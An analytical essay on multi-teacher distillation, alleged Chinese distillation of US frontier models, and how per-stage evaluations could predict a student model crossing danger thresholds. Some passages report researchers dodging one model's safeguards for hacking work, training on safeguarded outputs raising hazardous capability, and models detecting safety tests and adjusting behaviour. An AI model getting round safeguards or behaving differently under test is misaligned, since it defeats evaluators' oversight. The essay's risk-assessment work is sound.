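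Inferring how well a model performs a step from how well it performs the whole task is easier than the reverse. If a mistake in the first step would spoil the result, a model that completes the task must have performed that step correctly. Its error rate on such first steps therefore cannot exceed its failure rate on the whole task.

He and colleagues found the same asymmetry in a small test on an existing tool-use benchmark. Training on requests that need one tool did not transfer well to requests that need several, while training on requests that need several tools worked for both. They also compared reinforcement learning with imitation of worked solutions. Models trained by imitation did well on sequences like those in training but much worse on longer ones. Training on sequences helped only modestly when a new task required a skill the model had not learned.

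A laboratory that wants its student to combine two teachers' skills would therefore do best to add reinforcement learning on combined tasks after distillation. It needs tasks whose answers it can check, and checking is easier in software than in biology. Some of the student's ability to combine skills would then come from this practice rather than the teachers' text. Yuan and colleagues' experiments suggest that the laboratory could train the student to combine skills on tasks that are easy to check and expect some of the benefit to carry over to other tasks, but they tested this only on small artificial tasks.

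Software around the model can also help combine skills. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained a model inside a program that lets it split a long task into short ones and pass each to a fresh copy of a model. After training only on short tasks, the system could work on tasks 2 to 64 times as long, because each copy still received the kind of input it could handle. Such a program could also pass coding steps to one teacher and biology steps to another, combining their skills without training a student.

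## Models already trained on several frontier teachers

Most of the students described so far were small, and hardly any of them learned from closed models. If the US government is right, Chinese companies have been training much larger students on closed models. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of training on text from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

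### The teachers the agencies name

The agencies give these details for five of the companies:

| Company | Alleged teachers | Skills allegedly taken |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1; GPT-4, GPT-4o, "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano" and GPT-5; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash; Grok 4 | Legal work, writing, answering questions, agent tasks |
| Moonshot AI | Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Fable 5; GPT-3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, gpt-oss-20b, GPT-5, GPT-5 Codex and GPT-5 Pro; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Image; Grok Code Fast-1 | Software engineering, mathematics |
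| Alibaba | Claude 4, Opus and Sonnet; GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service, creating images and characters |
| MiniMax | Claude Code, Sonnet 4 and Opus; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Step-by-step reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1; GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 Codex, GPT-5.1, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini | Coding, agent tasks |

They accuse the sixth company, Z.AI, of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. All six companies therefore allegedly used teacher models from at least two American laboratories.

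The agencies also write that the companies try to distil "the best capabilities and proprietary features of each U.S. frontier model". That would be selection, with each skill coming from the teacher best at it. But the agencies list each company's teachers and skills separately, so we can't tell whether Moonshot, for example, took mathematics from one teacher and software engineering from another.

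Some of the teachers came out too late to have trained DeepSeek's V3 and R1. The agencies say that DeepSeek used twelve teachers to train these models between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, when only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the "Mini" model, of the twelve, were available. Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, after the period the agencies give.

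The agencies may have meant later versions as well. DeepSeek released V3.1 on August 21, 2025 (Reuters, *Chinese startup DeepSeek releases upgraded AI model*, 2025), only two weeks after GPT-5 and before Sonnet 4.5. V3.2, released in December, is late enough to have learned from every model on the list. MiniMax's list has a similar problem, because its M2 model came out in October 2025, before Gemini 3 Pro's release in November. M2.1, released in December, could have learned from Gemini 3 Pro.

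Moonshot also had little time to train Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, though the agencies say K3 learned from a significant amount of it. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, but shut off access within days because the Commerce Department had put it under export controls, as Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026). K3 came out on July 16, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026).

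Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot, replied that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and that distilling a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (*白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). His count leaves out the days in June when Fable 5 was available. Moonshot also could have fine-tuned a nearly finished K3 on Fable's text in the last few weeks before release, instead of training it on that text from scratch.

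Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives more reason for doubt. It describes Moonshot's use of Claude between May and July but never mentions Fable in connection with it. In a ten-day sample, the vast majority of Moonshot's requests went to Opus models. The only attempt on Fable that Anthropic describes came from Z.AI, which gave up.

### What the American laboratories report

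In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Google reported an attack that month involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. Anthropic also reported that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said that they had targeted Claude's most distinctive strengths, which were agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

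In September, Anthropic reported much larger numbers:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.AI's Chinese name) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These amounts are large enough to matter. The small published student solved more competition problems than its base model after training on 800,000 responses from DeepSeek-R1, and Alibaba's total is almost 190 times that. Besides collecting answers to imitate, Zhipu used Claude to write tasks, grade other models' answers and filter training data. Alibaba used it to help build the environments in which its own models practise through reinforcement learning. A teacher can therefore influence a student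 even when training rewards the student's own attempts.

Anthropic also describes how Zhipu chose its teachers for hacking. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu's researchers turned public records of software flaws into practice problems and tried to have Fable solve them. Fable's safeguards interfered, so they switched to another American laboratory's top model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade its answers. According to Anthropic, the researchers chose these two models because they thought the models had weaker safeguards. What a student model learns about hacking may therefore depend more on its teachers' safeguards than on their capabilities.

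Anthropic found that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the teacher's text contains little about either. Anthropic's explanation is that the student picks up general reasoning, which it can use in any subject. The student's knowledge of biology presumably comes from its earlier training, so distillation would combine the teacher's skill with what the student already knew. However, the company gives no scores, and it has a commercial interest in stopping distillation.

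### China's replies

China's foreign ministry urged the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The commerce ministry called the claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The Next Web reported that none of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory.

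White House official Michael Kratsios had already publicly made the accusation against Moonshot over K3 in July (Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026)). Researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026)). Moonshot attributed K3's improvement mainly to its original architecture (佘's *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026)).

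Both sides could be partly right, since a company can improve its architecture and also train on other models' text. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate when the teacher's owner permits it, but permission doesn't affect what the student model learns.

### Have any of these students passed their teachers?

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the day of the advisory that "the Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," according to ABC News.

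In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far models that anyone can download trail the best closed models available to the public. For each open model, he found the first day a closed model matched its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines many benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 337 points 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, compared with 95 days for K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1 when their weights were published.

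These figures compare each student with the newest closed models, but its alleged teachers are often older, so the figures support Bessent less than they seem to. By Raschka's measure, no closed model had reached 337 points before September 1. All the teachers that the agencies name for Moonshot came out before then, so K3.1 Pro scored higher than all of them, including Fable 5.

K3 outscored all its named teachers except Fable 5, because the other teachers date from 2025 or earlier. Fable 5 scores 163 on Epoch AI's index and K3 scores 158, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. R1 likewise beat every closed model released before September 12, 2024, including the original versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

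Training on teachers' text is unlikely to explain these leads by itself. DeepSeek trained R1 largely by rewarding it for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, and OpenAI had not trained GPT-4o to reason at length in this way. K3.1 Pro came out in October, more than a month after the advisory, so Moonshot may have used newer teachers that nobody has named.

Outscoring the best teacher on an overall index is also the easiest of the five standards to meet. A student can do it without beating the best teacher in every subject or solving any problem that all the teachers failed.

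On some tests, K3.1 Pro came close to models that were only weeks old. It scored 65.7 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work, and 佘 reports that only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 66.4. Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, made up of different tests, on which K3.1 Pro scored 55. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this put it behind Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 53. K3.1 Pro leads Fable 5.1 on this index but is only about level with it on the other, so the comparison again depends on which tests are used.

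Tests run through Moonshot's or DeepSeek's online service could also have measured a teacher instead of the student. Anthropic says that both companies forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Artificial Analysis had to use Moonshot's service to score K3.1 Pro because Moonshot had not yet published the weights. Anthropic does not allege that this affected any benchmark, and testers can rule out forwarding by running the published weights themselves.

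### Tests in hacking and biology

Open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. Since January 2026, they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking at six to seven months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a somewhat smaller gap, with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performing about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, that gap had been six to ten months.

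Kimi K3's abilities were uneven too. It scored close to Fable 5 on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind the leading models in a British hacking test, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. It was also much weaker at mathematics.

GLM-5.2 can be compared more directly with an alleged teacher. Axios reported in June that a general leaderboard ranked it alongside GPT-5.5, but the safety nonprofit SaferAI found it a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both hacking and biology (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Perhaps it lagged in these dangerous subjects because the teachers' safeguards limited what it could learn there. However, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks, so people could use all the ability it had.

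A lag of several months also doesn't make a student safe. In October, Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the source code of its fixes before users receive the update, and an attacker can work backwards from a fix to the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

None of these results shows a student outperforming all its alleged teachers in hacking or biology. But these are overall results, so a student could still have completed a particular attack that every teacher failed.

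### What further training can change

A student's abilities also depend on what its developer does after distillation. Moonshot trained K3 further to make K3.1 Pro, which it released about three months after K3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes the new model as strong in software security. It improved especially on tasks that require a model to write code, use tools, find errors and revise its work many times.

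Attacking a program takes many of the same skills, so the extra training may also have made K3.1 Pro better at hacking than K3. Tests of K3's teachers could not have predicted such a gain, because it would depend on Moonshot's later training. Part of any gain might be elicitation, meaning that the extra training brought out abilities K3 already had.

K3.1 Pro's weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune it for hacking.

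### Separating the teachers' contribution from the rest

Nobody outside these companies knows what mixture of text their models trained on. Counts of exchanges show how much data a company collected, but not how much it kept, which student model used the data, or what share of the training it made up. SCSP, an American think tank, concedes that benchmark results alone cannot separate a Chinese company's own progress from gains from distillation.

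The companies' own reinforcement learning makes it harder to tell which abilities a model got from its teachers. Yuan and colleagues found that rewarding a model for solving combined problems can teach it to combine skills it had only practised separately. If K3.1 Pro solved a problem that all its teachers failed, it might have combined two teachers' skills or learned the solution by trial and error. The Decoder also cites Moonshot's claim that K3's architecture delivers 2.5 times as much intelligence for the same computing power, which would improve the model regardless of the text it learned from.

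佘 argues that Chinese models don't depend on distillation, because K3.1 Pro improved after Anthropic strengthened its defences. But Moonshot could still have trained K3.1 Pro on text collected before then, including the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic counted between May and July.

A lower average score can also hide a lead in one subject. Suppose a student scores 5 points below its best teacher on nine benchmarks and 20 points above every teacher on the tenth. An index that averages all ten would show the student 2.5 points behind that teacher. If the tenth benchmark measured a dangerous skill, the index would hide the most important result.

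Outsiders could find such a lead by giving an open student and its alleged teachers the same tasks, with many attempts each, and looking for tasks that only the student completes. To learn where the ability came from, someone would also have to train the same model twice, with and without the teachers' text, and only the companies have the data to do that.

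## What evaluations of the teachers can and cannot tell about the student

The worry that a student could become more dangerous than all its teachers without warning rests on four premises:

1. Developers test each teacher alone.
2. Severe harm requires several abilities at once.
3. Different teachers lack different abilities.
4. One student can acquire all of these abilities.

If all four are true, teachers below a capability threshold can produce a student above it. This may not be common, and the teachers' test results might still have contained warning signs.

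### A task with two stages

In this hypothetical example with invented numbers, a dangerous task has two stages, and the second starts from the result of the first. Testers test each model on the first stage, then give it a correct first-stage result and test it on the second. The capability threshold is a 50% chance of completing the whole task.

Teacher A succeeds at the first stage 90% of the time and at the second 30% of the time. Teacher B has the opposite profile. If success at one stage is independent of success at the other, the chance of completing the task is the product of the two:

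| | First stage | Second stage | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Teacher B | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Student | 80% | 80% | 64% |

At each stage the student is weaker than the better teacher, but it completes the whole task more than twice as often as either teacher and crosses the threshold.

The teachers' final scores give no hint of this, since both are 27%. Their stage scores do, if someone reads them together. Suppose the student imitates its training text perfectly, and a share $w$ of the text on each stage comes from the teacher that is better at it. The student then succeeds at each stage with probability $0.9w+0.3(1-w)$:

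| Share of text from the better teacher | Success at each stage | Whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 36% |
| 68% | 71% | 50% |
| 83% | 80% | 64% |
| 100% | 90% | 81% |

So anyone with both sets of stage scores could have predicted, before training, that the student would cross the threshold if a little over two thirds of its text came from the better teacher, and that selection alone could not take it past 81%. With only A's scores, they would have known that a student as good as A at the first stage needs to reach 56% at the second, but not that a teacher for the second stage existed.

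The prediction assumes that the student switches teachers between stages. If it copies one teacher's whole solution at a time, A's strong first stage always leads into A's weak second stage, and the student completes 27% of tasks, like its teachers.

Composition is harder to predict than selection because tests of each stage can leave out the work of connecting them. The testers gave each model a clean first-stage result. In the real task, the student has to recognize when the first stage is finished and put its own result into a form it can use in the second. If it manages this only half the time, it completes 32% of tasks instead of 64%. The student can also do better than predicted. If it knows both fields, it may find a route that avoids the hard stage, and neither teacher's stage scores would measure its ability to do that.

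### When stage scores mislead

The example does not depend much on independence. If a model's success rates at the two stages are $p_1$ and $p_2$, its chance $P$ of succeeding at both must satisfy

$$\max(0,\;p_1+p_2-1)\;\le\;P\;\le\;\min(p_1,\;p_2)$$

however the two are related. Each teacher's chance is therefore between 20% and 30%, and the student's is between 60% and 80%. The teachers stay below the threshold and the student above it in every case.

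The true figure is probably towards the upper end, because some versions of a task are easier than others at every stage. Suppose the student always succeeds at both stages on easy versions and succeeds 60% of the time at each stage on hard ones. If half the versions are easy, it still averages 80% per stage but completes 68% of tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites evidence that tasks vary in this way. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, ran agents several times on the same tasks. In 83% of cases, an agent's runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases.

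This also affects how to interpret a teacher's 27% success rate. If every attempt has an independent 27% chance of success, an attacker who can recognise success has a 61% chance of getting at least one in three attempts, which exceeds 50% with only one teacher. If the teacher instead always solves 27% of the versions and never solves the rest, further attempts add nothing. A 50% threshold is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers also state how many attempts they allow.

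A more serious problem is that a model may do worse at a stage inside a longer task than in a separate test. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) chose questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts, then put several in one prompt. Accuracy fell by more than independent errors would explain. Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points when it had to answer ten hard science questions together. The models reasoned less about each question as the number of questions grew. In a typical case, putting two questions together would cut the reasoning on each by about 31%, and putting ten together would cut it by about 71%. Questions that needed long reasoning were affected most.

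Zhao found a similar effect when the steps formed a single task. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of information in the prompt.

In the two-stage example, a loss of 7 points at each stage would leave the student at 53%, and a loss of 10 would leave it at 49%, just under the threshold. Testing the teachers more thoroughly might not reveal where such losses will occur. Li and colleagues found that the questions that suffered most in combination were much the same for one model across group sizes, with a correlation of 0.81, but the correlation between different models was only 0.24. A student trained on a teacher's text might share more of the teacher's weak points, but they did not test that.

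Forecasts that extend results from short tasks to long ones face a related difficulty. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of all two-hour tasks. Ord has since concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the usual data cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, produces the same curve. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. It would complete 50% of the one-hour tasks and 41% of the two-hour tasks, although its risk never changes within a task.

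Stage scores are least useful when they are all nearly perfect. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both solved practically all of the longest tasks in its narrow hacking tests. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, a newer version of Mythos succeeded in six attempts out of ten and GPT-5.5 in three. The difference could be chance with so few attempts, but if it is real, and the steps are equally hard and independent, it corresponds to success rates of 98.4% and 96.3% per step. Telling those rates apart would take nearly 500 attempts at a step by each model. A small improvement from a second teacher could therefore double a student's success at the whole attack without showing in its scores on the separate skills.

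### How well the premises hold

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) criticises current thresholds for ignoring how capabilities interact. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that people can misuse models in combination even when each is safe by itself. Some recent studies have tested more than one model at a time, by giving volunteers models from several companies and measuring what the volunteers could do in biology. These studies show what people achieve with the teachers, which may differ from what one model with all the teachers' skills would achieve.

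The claim that severe harm needs several abilities also has exceptions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a narrow capability can have serious consequences if it works through a powerful interface or influences a critical decision, though several moderate abilities may also be enough in a suitable workflow. Where one ability is enough, the argument about students no longer applies, because testing the teacher that has it would already show the danger.

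For the remaining tasks, it matters whether a strong ability can make up for a weak one. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, use a formula that covers both possibilities. For each of the $K$ abilities a task requires, they take the margin $m_k$ by which the model's ability exceeds the demand, on a logarithmic scale. Leaving out a constant, the margins combine into

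$$z=-\frac{1}{\tau}\log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k e^{-\tau m_k}\Big)$$

and the model succeeds with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. When $\tau$ is close to zero, $z$ is the average margin, so strengths offset weaknesses. When $\tau$ is large, $z$ is the smallest margin, and the weakest ability decides the result.

Teacher A's scores of 90% and 30% correspond to margins of about 2.2 and −0.85. If its strengths fully compensate for its weaknesses, the formula gives A a 66% chance of success, so A is already above the threshold on its own. If its weakest ability determines the result, A has a 30% chance. The student has an 80% chance in both cases. The argument therefore works only for tasks with bottlenecks, such as those whose stages must all succeed.

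A teacher's average score across the stages of a task can hide a bottleneck. Suppose a dangerous task has ten independent stages, and a teacher succeeds 95% of the time at nine of them and 10% of the time at the other. Its average score is 86.5%, but it completes the whole task only 6% of the time. A student that learns the weak stage from another teacher, and so reaches 95% on all ten, completes the task 60% of the time. That is about ten times as often as the first teacher, though the student's average score is only 8.5 points higher.

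That requires a teacher that is good at the missing stage. If B had the same success rates as A, 90% at one stage and 30% at the other, the best available text would give the student a 27% chance of completing both. Frontier models share many of their mistakes, so this may be common. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three tasks that correspond to steps on a path to biological harm. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on one task, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had perfect scores on another, so their strengths differ somewhat. But as a group, the models were weakest at the task with the least published guidance, so combining them would help least on that task.

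Even when its teachers have complementary abilities, a student may not learn all of them. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) warns that a student's score on the main test does not show that it kept the teacher's other abilities. The students that recovered nearly all of their teachers' gains shared an origin with those teachers, unlike a student trained on rival companies' models. In the two-stage example, the student needs about 71% at each stage to cross the threshold, so falling well short at either stage is enough to keep it below.

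Closed teachers also refuse to write some dangerous material, so the student's training text may not cover a critical stage. This is a good objection where the stage depends on specific hazardous knowledge that the student has not learned elsewhere. It is weaker where the missing ability is harmless by itself, such as debugging a program or planning a long series of experiments, because there is no reason to block it. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that training an open model on harmless-looking answers from safeguarded models can still raise its hazardous capability.

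### What the student adds to using both teachers

Someone with access to both teachers who gives the first stage to A and the second to B completes the task 81% of the time, while the student completes it 64% of the time. By this comparison, the student gives an attacker no new capability.

The 81% figure depends on the user knowing how to divide the task, which model to trust with each part, and how to pass the result from one model to the other. People without expertise often don't manage this. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices several leading models to use as they liked. The novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% after statistical adjustment, but on most of the tests a single model working alone scored higher than they did. The best model scored 49% on one test and the assisted novices 25%, and on another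 the scores were 61% and 42%. But the novices beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, by 28% to 21%, so joint use sometimes does better than a single model.

Results were poorer still in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices over eight weeks. Half could use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the others had only the internet. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the main sequence of three tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. Yet the group with the models got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, so help with many of the steps need not produce more completed tasks.

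These results count against the 81%, and they also suggest a limit on what the student could add. If the person doing the lab work is the bottleneck, putting both teachers' knowledge in one model may change little. A student matters more where a model can do the whole task itself, as in much of hacking.

The number of people who can use a model matters as well as its success rate. Murray and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, estimate the yearly damage from a type of cyberattack from four factors. In essence they multiply:

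$$\text{expected damage}=N\times f\times P\times D$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $f$ the attempts each makes in a year, $P$ the chance that an attempt succeeds and $D$ the damage if it does. Suppose that ten groups could coordinate two closed teachers, and that a hundred could run a student whose weights anyone can download. With one attempt each, the first would succeed about 8 times and the second 64 times. The student is less capable than the two teachers together, yet it causes eight times the damage.

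A company can also watch how customers use its closed model, block accounts and improve its safeguards. None of that works on downloaded weights. But it is uncertain how much protection these measures give. In Zhang, Knight and colleagues' study, about 90% of the novices with AI access gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards. Those models date from 2025, and newer safeguards may be harder to get past, since Fable 5's safeguards interfered with Zhipu's work on hacking. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that nobody knows how much risk open models add to the existing risk from closed ones.

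How much risk a new model seems to add depends on which models it is compared with. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compared it with closed models and with open models that were already available, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. This is reasonable for a single release, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that small increases can add up over successive releases even when each looks acceptable. If ten releases in a row each raise the chance of completing the two-stage task by four percentage points, that chance climbs from 27% to 67%. When each student can become the next student's teacher, it is better to compare each new model with a fixed starting point than with the latest release.

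### Testing the student directly

When competent people test a student directly before release, they don't need the teachers' scores to judge whether it is above the threshold. A student that completes the task 64% of the time is above it, whether it got there by selection, composition or its developer's own training. The teachers' scores can help the testers decide what to look for, but the direct test result takes precedence.

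Not every student gets such a test, and outsiders often can't find out which ones do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, so lax practice exists in more than one country. In China, the state research institute CAICT rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and put two in its high-risk category. But according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, most of the institute's published results are anonymised, so readers cannot connect a risk with a particular model, let alone with its teachers.

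A developer can test a student only after training it, when the weights already exist and someone could steal them. The developer can use the teachers' scores to forecast the student's capabilities earlier, while there is still time to choose different training text or tighten security. Once the developer has published the weights, it cannot withdraw them in response to a bad test result.

A test result also applies only to the model version and tools that were tested. After AISI had reported on Mythos Preview, it received a newer version, which became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks. The version of a teacher that writes a student's training text may likewise be stronger than the one testers examined.

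Finally, the student may behave differently because it recognises the test. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that the Singapore laboratory Neo Research found several Chinese models could do this and adjusted their behaviour. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on a measure of such awareness. Neo Research was testing how models act when something threatens their goals, not whether they can carry out an attack. Still, a student that held back its abilities in a test would score too low. If it scored far below all its teachers at a stage they had taught it, testers would have a reason to try harder to draw out its abilities.

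### Reporting scores by stage

The simplest remedy is to publish or share a score for each stage of a dangerous task along with the final result. Several groups already design tests this way. Liu and colleagues recommend that the tasks in a biology benchmark together cover a path to harm, though they acknowledge their own three tasks omit some steps. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) links tests to phases of such a path. Murray and colleagues divide nine types of cyberattack into steps and ask experts how a given benchmark score would change the chance of success. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, because the science of AI risk modelling is young and their method has limitations.

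Scores for underlying abilities could extend this to untested tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives each model a profile of 18 abilities and compares it with the demands of a task. In one case, changing the mix of questions lowers a model's score from 62% to 40%, while its estimated ability stays at 4.3. These profiles predicted results on unfamiliar tasks much better than average accuracy did. For a student with two teachers, the teachers' profiles could show which abilities it might inherit from each, but not whether it would learn to use them together.

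Stage scores help only if someone can see both teachers' results and they come from comparable tests. Each developer knows its own model's scores and may not want to show them to a rival. An institute like AISI, which tests several companies' models, is better placed to compare them. Refusals can also leave gaps where the information matters most, as when some models in Liu and colleagues' study refused every version of one task. Publishing all the results would tell an attacker which model to use for each stage, so it may be safer to share the details in confidence.

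### Tests that combine stages

Testers also need tasks that run from beginning to end, because separate scores don't measure how well a model connects the stages. But if a model fails early in such a task, the test can't measure its ability at later stages. Teacher B is excellent at the second stage but would fail the first 70% of the time, so most of its runs would end before it reached the second.

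Testers can get both kinds of information by starting some runs from the beginning and others from a correct intermediate result. If a model does better at the second stage with the testers' result than with its own, some of its difficulty lies in connecting the stages. Zhao proposes a similar check, in which a model works on the same problem at two lengths and testers compare its accuracy up to a fixed point. Forecasters could then tell whether they can multiply stage scores or need to reduce them first.

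Testing the teachers together, with software that passes work between them, gives the most direct estimate of the 81%. It measures what an attacker could already do without training anything, and gives a rough idea of what a very good student might achieve. The developers would have to cooperate by switching off their safeguards, since otherwise the test would measure the safeguards as well as the abilities.

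### Safety margins based on the best teacher at each stage

A developer could also set a safety margin for the student before training it. For each stage $j$, let $E_j$ be the highest success rate of any teacher and $s_j$ the rate of the model the student starts from. If training closes a fraction $r$ of the gap between them, a forecast for the whole task is

$$\hat P=\prod_j\big(s_j+r\,(E_j-s_j)\big)$$

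If the starting model succeeds 40% of the time at each stage, the forecast for $r=0.8$ is 80% per stage and 64% overall, the same as the student in the example. The overall forecast falls to 42% at $r=0.5$, and it exceeds the threshold when $r$ is above about 0.61. A cautious developer would use $r=1$, which gives 81%, and apply the stronger safeguards until a direct test showed they were unnecessary.

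The cautious version would raise many false alarms. The product of the best rates can rise but never fall when the developer adds a teacher, even if the student learns nothing from it, and with ten teachers most students would appear dangerous. The product is not a strict upper limit either, because some students have beaten their best teacher on a benchmark, further reinforcement learning can add abilities that no teacher had, and the formula leaves out any new route to the goal. It is more useful for deciding which students to test first than for replacing the tests.

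Tse and colleagues argue for extra caution with open models on other grounds. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, wrote their framework with Z.AI, one of the companies American agencies accuse of distilling closed models. They recommend judging an open model by the greatest capability a well-resourced group could get from it through fine-tuning, and treating it as having crossed a threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed model. They also tell developers to retest the affected parts of a model after any material change in its training data or later training, without relying on earlier assessments. Adding a new teacher would presumably count as such a change.

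### Checking predictions against real students

These forecasts don't deserve much trust until someone compares them with results. Before Hong and colleagues' trial ended, for example, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of the novices with AI models and 12% of those without would complete the main sequence. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, so the forecasters overestimated both the success rate and the difference that the models would make.

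*PACE* (2026) predicts a model's score on long agent tasks from its answers to simpler questions. It fits the prediction to one group of models and tests it on others. The same procedure could work for distillation, but the test models would have to include students of several teachers, because training on teachers' text might raise scores on simple questions more than scores on long tasks.

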